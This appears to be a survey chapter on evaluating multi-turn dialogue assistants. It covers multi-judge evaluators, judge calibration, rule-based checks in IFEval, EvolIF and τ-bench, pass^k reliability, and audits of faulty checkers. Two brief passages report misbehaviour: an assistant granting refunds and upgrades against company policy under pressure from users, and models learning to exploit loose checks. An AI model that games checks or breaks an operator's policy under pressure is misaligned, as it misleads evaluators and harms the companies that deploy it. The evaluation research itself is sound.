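Using a panel for every evaluation is expensive. Tang, Feng and colleagues used one only to train a small evaluator called MTDEval (*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, 2025). Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, compared about 11,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations, picking the better one or calling the two equal, both overall and on ten aspects such as accuracy and creativity.

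In MTDEval, an 8-billion-parameter language model converts a conversation into a list of numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a quality score. Training changes only the small network. The more one conversation outscores another, the higher the probability that it is better.

The training data doesn't include the right answers, so the method also estimates how reliable each judge is. It gives each judge two rates: how often it picks the first conversation when the first is better, and how often it picks the second when the second is better. Training adjusts the evaluator and these rates together to make the judges' verdicts as likely as possible.

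Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are right 60% of the time. A picks the first conversation, while B and C pick the second. If the first is better, the probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the second is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Without other evidence, the first conversation therefore has an 80% chance of being better, even though a majority vote would choose the second.

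MTDEval agreed with people on 79.0% of MT-Bench reply pairs, ties included, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for DeepSeek-R1. It was weaker at rating MT-Bench conversations one at a time, where its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. MTDEval outputs a score without writing any text, so it took only 0.10 seconds per conversation, about a quarter of the time a general model of the same size needed, but it can't explain a low score.

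Training MTDEval on all five judges gave better results than training it on any one of them. But leaving out DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable judge, lowered agreement with people by at most 1.6 points, so the other four evidently supplied most of the same information. Comparisons keep simple offsets out of the training data, since a judge that overrates both conversations can still pick the better one. Shared biases are harder to keep out because the method treats agreement between judges as a sign that they are right. If all five tend to pick the more confidently worded conversation, MTDEval will probably learn the same bias.

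### New versions of the same judge

A judge can also start scoring higher or lower when its developer updates it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded student essays, some on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56). All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result steadier but no more accurate.

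A new version of a judge can change which items rank highest as well as the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Neither study used conversations, but the problem isn't specific to essays or proposals. An assistant's score may rise between evaluations only because the judge became more lenient. *GIM* (2026) concludes that adding another judge's scores to a single-judge leaderboard requires first measuring and subtracting the difference in leniency.

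### Putting judges on one scale

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested such a correction on two sets of spoken conversations. The first, CANDOR, contains recordings of strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered questions about how the conversation had gone. The researchers turned the answers for 1,636 conversations into success scores. Four judge models rated the same conversations from 0 to 10. Three could work from either the audio or a transcript, and the fourth used only transcripts.

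The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' own. The highest correlation was 0.32, for Phi-4-Multimodal when given the audio. The best versions of three judges told very successful conversations from very unsuccessful ones at least 90% of the time, but choosing the longer conversation was right 83% of the time. On more typical pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer conversation was right 61% of the time. Showing a judge both conversations at once gave no clear advantage, and two models picked whichever came first about 90% of the time.

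The judges also used the scale differently, so the researchers fitted a linear adjustment for each one on 32 conversations with known human scores. The version they recommend matches the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean:

adjusted score = human mean + (human spread / judge's spread) × (score − judge's mean)

On a 10-point scale, the human scores for the 32 conversations have a mean of 7.85 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Suppose a strict judge's scores for the same conversations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A 7 from this judge is one standard deviation above its mean, so rescaled to match the human scores it becomes 7.85 + 0.94 = 8.79.

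The second set, from Voice Arena, has 200 phone-style conversations in which a caller books a flight or reschedules a passenger. The agent is one of four AI systems or a person. Human raters compared the conversations in pairs and said which agent had handled the task better and which sounded more human. Züfle and colleagues applied the adjustment from CANDOR unchanged. It reduced the average distance between two judges' sets of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29, where distance means how far one set would have to move to match the other. Fitting the line a different way reduced the distance to 0.19.

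The judges' scores were now on a common scale, but most judges still couldn't identify the better conversation. The table shows how often each judge, using its best prompt, chose the same conversation as the majority of human raters.

| | Handled the task better | Sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Rule: pick the shorter conversation | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
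| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 38.4% | 37.9% |

Phi-4-Multimodal's 67.2% was the only result above the rule among all the combinations of model and input tested. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B came close on both questions, but its figures are averages over two speech-to-text programs. On the task question, it was right about 73% of the time with one program's transcripts and 56% with the other's. Qwen3-Omni-30B did worse than chance. A preference for long conversations could explain that, since longer conversations were better in CANDOR's small talk but worse in flight booking, but the researchers didn't test this.

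The adjustment could not have improved any of these results. It shifts and rescales a judge's scores without changing their order, so the judge still picks the same conversation. Even random scores would have the right mean and spread after adjustment, but they would contain no information about the conversations. Scores can therefore be comparable without being accurate, and an evaluator has to check accuracy separately, against human labels for the same kind of conversation.

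All four judges were small open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Stronger judges may well outperform the rule that picks the shorter conversation, but they would have to do so with their original scores.

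## What can rules check in a conversation, and how?

A rule-based check, such as a word counter, has no judge offset, but someone first has to turn the requirement into code. For conversations, developers have written checks for the form of a reply, answers they know in advance, and changes to a database.

### The form of one reply

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which tests only verifiable constraints. It spreads 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or valid JSON (a structured format that other programs can read), over about 500 single-turn prompts. A separate small program checks each type. For a word limit, the program splits the reply at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with the limit.

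Many prompts contain several constraints, so IFEval reports two kinds of accuracy. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model met, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met every one. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower, as with rubric items.

Both kinds have a strict and a loose version. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON. The strict version fails this reply and the loose version passes it. The right verdict depends on how the output is used, because a person can skip the opening but a program that expects JSON may stop working.

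### Adding turns

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. All 14 models tested did worse with every additional turn. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third.

A model may do worse because it has lost track of earlier instructions or because it can't satisfy so many at once. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that helps separate these causes. Its benchmark has 71 conversations about images, with up to 20 turns and six instructions, such as to use at most four sentences per reply or to start every sentence with the letter S. Each instruction applies to all later replies. A reply's score is the fraction of the instructions given so far that it follows.

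The average score of three models fell from 0.81 in turn 1 to 0.64 in turn 20. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the prompt, so that the models didn't have to find them in the history, raised the score over all turns from 0.77 to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.65 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, and from 0.47 to 0.74 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sonnet could evidently follow almost all the instructions once reminded, but Gemini still missed about a quarter of them.

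These models are now outdated, and newer ones handle three turns well. In *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark in which instructions also accumulate, GPT-5-mini met every constraint in all three turns in 96% of conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 95% and GPT-5 in 90%. Some open models still declined sharply. Qwen3-235B in thinking mode met all constraints in 92% of first turns but only 68% of third turns.

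### Keeping a list of constraints

If instructions only accumulate, the checking program can simply add each new one to a list. But people change their minds, and then the program also has to update the list:

1. Start with any constraints in the system prompt.
2. After each user message, add the new constraints, replace the ones the user has changed and delete the ones the user has withdrawn.
3. Run the program for every constraint on the list on the assistant's reply, and record which ones pass.
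4. Carry the list over to the next turn.

Here is an invented variation on the dinner conversation. The last two columns compare this method with a naive checker that adds constraints but never changes or deletes them.

| Turn | What the user wants | Constraints in force | Reply | Passed, updated list | Passed, naive list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A main course; every reply under 80 words and without bullet points | Under 80 words; no bullet points | 50 words, no bullet points | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
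| 2 | An invitation | Under 80 words; no bullet points | 95 words, no bullet points | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | A dip recipe; replies may now have up to 120 words | At most 120 words; no bullet points | 110 words, no bullet points | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | A shopping list; bullet points are now fine | At most 120 words | 60 words, ten bullet points | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

The assistant made one mistake, in turn 2, so it met all the constraints in 75% of the turns. The naive checker reports 25% because it still enforces the old word limit in turn 3 and fails a shopping list in turn 4 for using bullet points, which the user had just allowed. A checker that reads only the latest message wrongly passes the long invitation in turn 2.

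Each constraint also needs a scope. If the user wants an invitation to include the word "Saturday" and later asks for a shopping list, the program should check the invitation for the word once and then stop checking. Otherwise, the shopping list will fail for not mentioning Saturday.

Updating the list of active constraints is the weak point. A program can easily count words, but it can't easily tell that "bullet points are fine now" cancels a constraint from three turns earlier. In real conversations, a person or a language model has to make that decision, and if they get it wrong, the verdict is wrong even when the count is exact.

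### EvolIF

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by setting the correct list before the user message is written. In its benchmark, EvolIF, a program decides how the list changes, and a language model then writes a user message that expresses the change. Automatic checks flagged 1.26% of the messages for not expressing their constraints properly. Human reviewers corrected about 40% of these, and the rest were false alarms.

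EvolIF keeps a separate list of constraints for each topic in a conversation. If the user moves from a travel plan to a poem and back, the program restores the travel plan's constraints and may alter them. EvolIF also sorts constraints into 12 groups and allows at most one from each group at a time, so a user can't demand all capitals and all lowercase letters together. Programs check nine of the groups. GPT-4.1 scores the other three, which concern emotion, style and the reader's age, from 1 to 10, and 7 or more is a pass.

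A conversation ends when the assistant has failed three turns in a row. GPT-5's conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 16.4 turns, with 11.4 successes. GPT-5's success rate is 72.9% across all turns, but 66.4% when each conversation counts equally. Neither rate could reach 100%, because every conversation ends with three failures. One that ends after 20 turns can score at most 85%.

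The results also differ greatly between constraints. The ten models, all from 2025, avoided forbidden words 89% of the time on average, but used a keyword exactly the required number of times only 36% of the time. GPT-5 got the count right 91% of the time and Kimi K2 24%. To do so, a model has to keep track of the count throughout the reply. Such constraints are popular in tests because a program can check them instantly, even though few users would ask for them.

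### Answers known in advance

A reply can satisfy every constraint on its form and still be wrong. Epstein and colleagues' score, for instance, does not measure whether the assistant answered the question correctly. If the test's author knows the right answer, a program can extract the assistant's answer and compare the two.

To test a conversation this way, the test author needs questions whose answers depend on earlier turns. Han (2025) found in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.81 on the second turn of MT-Bench when it saw the whole conversation and 7.80 when it saw only the latest message. Either most of these questions can be answered without the first turn, or the LLM judge failed to detect that the replies didn't account for it.

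Han's own benchmark, MultiTurnInstruct, has about 1,100 conversations covering nine tasks, seven of which require an exact answer. In one, the user sees a list of four to eight products and keeps replacing the criteria for choosing among them. Only one product fits the latest criteria, so an assistant that still applies old criteria usually names the wrong product. In another task, commands about a calendar or the room temperature have different priorities, and the assistant should carry out a command only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. In the privacy task, the user asks the assistant to keep something secret, such as a credit card number, and the reply instead passes if the program does not find the secret in it.

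### A hundred turns with an answer at each one

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn conversations with a known answer at every turn. In each turn the user reports one or more events and asks a question. For example, turn 7 might report that a warehouse received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 might ask how many crates of that part the warehouse now holds. Other conversations are about budgets, laboratory containers and project schedules. A separate program keeps the correct records and calculates each answer without using the assistant's replies, so a mistake in turn 8 doesn't change the right answer in turn 9.

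Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. It was just as low (10 to 14%) in turns 21 to 100 of conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions don't explain the drop. In those same turns of the easy conversations, accuracy was 82 to 86% when the prompt contained a correct summary of the records instead of the conversation history.

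The summary shortened the prompt, removed the assistant's earlier replies and supplied correct figures, so this comparison can't show which change mattered most. A smaller experiment on 48 math problems, each revealed piece by piece, came closer to isolating the effect of removing the replies. Without its own earlier replies in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems instead of 69%, and Mistral-7B solved 35% instead of 6%. Each reply had to end with a line giving either a number or a request for more information, so that a program could easily find the answer.

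The models are small or old, and current ones would probably manage more turns. In Şenol's preparatory tests, even the hardest questions were too easy for the newer Gemma 4 31B. How many turns the best models would manage is still unknown.

The study also supports grading against exact answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but its replies' score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated replies to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol used automatic measures rather than an LLM judge, but a judge that scored only the coherence and consistency of the reasoning would probably have missed most of the decline too.

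### The state of a database

When an assistant can take actions, a program can check the results. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service conversations, does this by examining a database. The assistant gets tools, or functions, for reading and changing the database, and a policy document with the company's rules. It can learn the simulated user's goal only by talking to the user.

Suppose a customer wants to return a jar of tahini from a grocery order and asks how much the refund will be. The assistant looks up the order, checks the policy, asks for confirmation and calls the tool that registers the return. After the conversation, a program runs the actions that the task's author listed as correct on a fresh copy of the database, then compares the result with the assistant's final database.

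This final-state check fails an assistant that returned the whole order, sent the refund to the wrong card, or announced the return without calling the tool. It doesn't penalize an assistant for looking up the order three times or asking its questions in an unusual sequence, because neither changes the database. But it also misses any mistake that doesn't change the database, such as not asking for the customer's confirmation when the policy requires it.

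The database can't show whether the customer learned the refund amount, so the task's writer can list facts that the assistant must mention, such as "6.50". The program searches the assistant's messages for each fact by plain substring matching, so "$6.50" passes and "six and a half dollars" fails. A task counts as solved only if the database is right and the messages contain every listed fact.

### What τ²-bench added

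In τ-bench, only the assistant can act, but in technical support the customer often has to do something too, such as restart a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. If the assistant suggests turning off airplane mode, the user can call the tool for that and report what happens.

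A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small problems. Each problem has one function that creates it, for example by turning on airplane mode, another that solves it, and a third that tests whether the phone now has service. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and chose 114 for the benchmark. They checked automatically that each task's solution works and that the task remains unsolved until every step is complete.

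The telecom test checks only whether certain conditions hold at the end, so an assistant can pass even if the user also changed an unrelated setting. Comparing whole databases would be stricter, because any difference would fail the assistant, even a harmless one.

τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task uses the ones that suit it:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Database | The final database matches the expected one |
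| Status | Certain conditions hold at the end, such as a working connection |
| Communicated information | The assistant's messages contain the required facts |
| Actions | The required tool calls appear in the conversation |
| Natural-language statement | The conversation fits a description, such as that the assistant found the cause |

Each check returns 1 or 0, and the task's score is the product of the checks it uses, so failing any one check makes the score 0. For example, if the refund is right in the database but the assistant never mentions the amount, the score is 1 × 0 = 0.

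The last kind of check needs an LLM judge, and versions of the benchmark differ in whether they use it. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success in the retail and airline domains by the database and the communicated information alone. In Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version in a UK government collection of tests, a grading model also checks whether the assistant met each airline task's goals. Airline scores from the two versions may therefore measure slightly different things.

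Giving the user tools also made the simulation more reliable. Annotators who read conversations with a user simulated by GPT-4.1 found user mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations, where the user had tools. These mistakes made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively, so even a perfect assistant would have failed those tasks.

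### Scores then and now

When τ²-bench appeared in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Guiding the user was a large part of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher when it controlled all the tools itself. Inspect Evals has since reported 94% for GPT-5 on telecom, 83% on retail and 58% on airline. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. GPT-5.1 was first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* airline leaderboard on November 20, 2026, with 80.0%, but OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host models.

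Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the newest version in the company's series, corrects some old tasks and adds harder ones. In its banking domain, the policy is a collection of documents about 215,000 tokens long, and the assistant can use some of its tools only after finding them there. Most tasks still end with a database comparison. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

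### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an assistant that gets the same request right every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an assistant succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

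Suppose an assistant succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, or 75%, and *k* is 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates on average, because the fourth power raises the estimate more after a lucky set of attempts than it lowers it after an unlucky one.

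Two assistants with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. One that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that solves each task in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^4 of 21%. The first is more useful to a company that can find out which tasks the assistant fails and send those to a person.

The similarly named pass@k is much easier to satisfy, because it needs only one success in *k* attempts. Any four of the eight attempts above include at least two successes, so pass@4 is 100%.

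Barres and colleagues ran every task four times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about half the tasks in both the airline and telecom domains on a single attempt, but its pass^k fell faster on telecom as *k* increased, so its successes there were less repeatable. Epstein and colleagues also measured repeatability, but for the form of replies, by generating four replies to each message. All four followed every instruction in only 11% of cases for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

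The simulated user also varies between attempts, and the user's mistakes lower the assistant's pass^k. If the user makes an airline task impossible in a random 13% of attempts, a perfect assistant has a pass^4 of only 0.87⁴, or 57%.

A low pass^k can mean that an assistant is inconsistent or just weak. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if the assistant always solves or always fails the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Six successes in eight attempts give 0.25. They combined this score with other measures, such as whether an assistant copes with rephrased requests and faulty tools, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models.

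## When do rule-based checks give the wrong verdict?

A rule-based check gives the same conversation the same verdict every time, so repeating it neither reveals a mistake in the rule nor averages it away. Errors by LLM judges are easier to notice because they can vary between runs. In the benchmark LiveMCPBench, a judge model writes new criteria for each task and then grades the assistant against them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 runs of the same assistant on the benchmark's 95 tasks produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the assistant, which also varied between runs, but it still shows the risk of relying on a single score.

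The table shows four kinds of error, using the tahini refund and the dinner conversation as examples.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The test's author lists the refund as $65.00 instead of $6.50 | The right amount fails and the wrong one passes |
| Rule too narrow | The program searches for "6.50", but the assistant writes "six and a half dollars" | False fail |
| Rule too loose | The program searches the hummus recipe for "sesame" and finds nothing | False pass |
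| No rule | The policy requires the customer's confirmation, but no check covers it | False pass |

### A correct total that failed

Vaghasiya and colleagues found a wrong expected answer in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The user asked the assistant to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the assistant, Kimi K2.6, answered $708. The final database matched the expected one, and all five expected tool calls were correct. But the check for communicated information required the answer to contain "1628", a total that includes flights the user had asked to cancel. The answer failed that check, so the whole task was scored as a failure.

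An assistant that ignored the cancellations and answered $1,628 would have passed this check. Accepting more ways of writing the number wouldn't have helped, because the check expected the wrong number.

Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under retail, but flight reservations belong to the airline domain. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) independently found the same error in airline task 7 and corrected the total to $708.

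The audit covered 496 tasks from four benchmarks for assistants that use software tools. Three experts reviewed the full records and judged whether the assistant had done what the user wanted. This took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Rules | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Rules | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
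| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The two benchmarks that mainly use rules were wrong on 51 of 312 tasks (16%), and the two that use judges were wrong on 41 of 184 (22%). The tasks differed, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the methods. The researchers also tested only one assistant on each benchmark, and another might run into different errors. Of the 11 errors in τ²-bench, eight were false fails and three were false passes.

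### Invalid tasks and a misleading average

Yano and colleagues found more errors in τ-bench while making a Japanese version of it. They repaired 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks, although others had already revised the benchmark. In one airline task, the user wanted a flight of at most three hours including layovers, but the expected actions included a flight of 7.5 hours. In two retail tasks, the expected exchange was impossible given the database.

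An assistant could pass other tasks only by luck. If a user has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which one to use, the assistant has to guess. The final-state check accepts only the card in the reference solution, so an assistant that chooses at random between two cards passes half the time.

Invalid tasks can hide large differences between assistants. On the six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts before the repairs, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 33%. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 78% and GPT-OSS-20B in 11%. Each figure comes from only 18 attempts, and the repaired tasks were in Japanese while the originals were in English. Language may explain part of GPT-OSS-20B's drop but is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, since that model did worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no changes.

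Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how τ-bench averages its results. The benchmark treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline attempts with empty replies, yet scored 93.3%, the highest of 11 models and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When the researchers counted these faults as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while the scores of strong models changed little.

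This error can occur even if every individual verdict is right. A benchmark that excludes attempts should therefore report how many it excluded and why.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, compares the state of a simulated system with an expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of its multi-turn tasks. The assistant had failed 25 of them, 20 because the states didn't match. In some of those 20, the assistant had skipped a required action, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in a detail irrelevant to the request. The paper doesn't give the number of each.

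Errors from overly narrow rules are easier to measure in mathematics, where most questions have one right answer that people can write in many ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one study, at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7 to 14% of correct math answers and 42 to 65% of correct general-science answers.

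A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Another study in the review tested four configurations of common math checkers on the same answers, all of which were equivalent to the reference answer but written differently. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most tolerant 95.2%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 math answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models graded the answers again and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of those and found only one that was wrong. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

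The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers, and these two shares can be very different. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of the right ones. The table shows the results for two assistants that each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 950 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 80 | 95 |
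| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 29% | 66% |

The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but most of the stronger assistant's recorded failures are checker errors. This is one reason to be suspicious of the last few points on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved.

### Wrong answers that pass

Tests of computer code, by contrast, tend to give false passes. They run the code on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set gave false fails.

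Math checkers can also be too loose. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. That tolerance may be harmless in a physics problem, but it would be a mistake in a conversation about a bank balance.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested how many wrong outputs a carelessly written checker can let through. Ray wrote checkers with typical programming mistakes, paired them with stricter versions, and ran both on the same generated outputs.

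| Type of output | Wrong outputs accepted by the careless checker | Accepted by the stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray put the mistakes in on purpose and designed the outputs to trigger them, so these rates don't measure how often checkers fail in normal use. The result for math-verify, an existing math checker, is more informative. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs and rejected none of 40 right ones. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether such a reply should pass depends on what the test requires.

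Models can also learn to exploit a loose check, in which case a false pass rate measured beforehand may be far too low.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts responses depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Rules that match answers mostly reject correct responses, while rules that test only a substitute for the real requirement accept incorrect ones. When language models wrote new tests to repair loose ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

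All these rates come from mathematics, code and tool calls. They show that both kinds of error can be common, but they aren't estimates for open dialogue. A program that checks a dinner invitation for the word "Saturday" could have a much higher or lower error rate.

### Requirements without a check

Whenever the expected outcome is an unchanged database, a final-state check also passes an assistant that does nothing. In one of the three false passes in τ²-bench, the user asked to return two orders, and the assistant transferred the user to a human agent without calling the tool for returns. The database stayed the same, as expected, and no other check required the return, so the conversation passed.

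Sometimes a rule-based check works as intended but covers only part of what people want. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. In that study, the projects' maintainers would not have accepted half of the solutions that passed.

A pass or fail verdict also doesn't show how serious a failure is. On τ-bench's airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 (five successes in five attempts). But when simulated users pushed for an exception to the company's policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting refunds, credits or upgrades it should have refused.

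### Testing the checker

An evaluator can run a checker on outputs whose correct verdict is known. Ray did this while improving a checker for tool calls. The first version only confirmed that the required fields were present, and it accepted 87% of the bad calls. Checking the tool name lowered this to 75%, and checking the field values lowered it to 37%. Three further checks brought it to zero.

The test set should include good outputs as well as bad ones. In Ray's test, the checker jsonschema rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them. The test had no good calls, so it couldn't show whether jsonschema would have rejected those too. A test set for the sesame check in the dinner conversation would need a recipe with tahini, which should fail, and one that recommends sunflower seed butter "instead of tahini", which should pass.

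### Reviewing failures

Invalid tasks often leave a pattern in the results. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost no assistant solved, or that stronger assistants failed more often than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write instructions for LLM judges that reviewed the conversations, then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 original tasks. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database or the grading.

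Leaving out these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Since hardly any model solved these tasks every time, removing them would have raised the average just as much if they were valid but very difficult. The higher figure is fairer only if the tasks were invalid. Barres and colleagues later fixed wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in τ³-Bench, many of them after outside audits, which supports at least part of the diagnosis.

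An evaluator who reviews only failed conversations will miss false passes, so they should also read a sample of the conversations that passed. Yano and colleagues' review had the same limitation, because they looked for invalid tasks mainly among those that one model failed at least twice in three attempts.

Language models can do some of this review before anyone runs the benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, its software setup and the program that checks answers. This revealed 12 errors in ScienceAgentBench that its creators later confirmed, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the benchmark. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the checking program searched for the drugs' names.

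Five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks, for less than $15. A person still needs to check the models' reports, and the method isn't designed for open-ended conversations.

### Accepting equivalent answers

A program can reduce false fails by converting answers to a common form before comparing them, so that "$6.50" and "6.5 dollars" count as the same amount. For a database, it can compare only the fields that matter to the request or accept any of several final states. The wide range among the four math configurations suggests that such changes can make a large difference.

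It is sometimes better to change the task. For tasks with several payment cards, Yano and colleagues added the user's choice of card to the instructions, which left only one right outcome. This makes the check reliable but the conversation less realistic, because real customers often leave such details out.

Each additional form that a checker accepts may also let in wrong answers. In Ray's test, a stricter math checker avoided math-verify's ten false passes but could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. It rejected none of the 40 right answers in this set, but it might reject a right answer in a format it can't read. When there are too many valid forms to list, a language model can recheck the answers the rule rejects, as Xu and colleagues propose.

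## How are rules and judges combined into one verdict?

There are four common ways to combine rules with LLM judges, one of which is to have a judge recheck what a rule rejects. The table shows how each of the four could work in the dinner conversation.

| Design | What happens | In the dinner conversation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Each requirement goes to the grader that can decide it | A program counts the words, and a judge decides whether the recipe contains sesame | pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ |
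| Gating | A rule runs first, and a failure settles the score | A reply over 80 words scores 0, however good the recipe is | score = *g* × *J* |
| Extraction | A model picks facts out of the text, and a program compares them | A model lists the ingredients, and a program compares them with a list of sesame products | verdict = *f*(extracted facts) |
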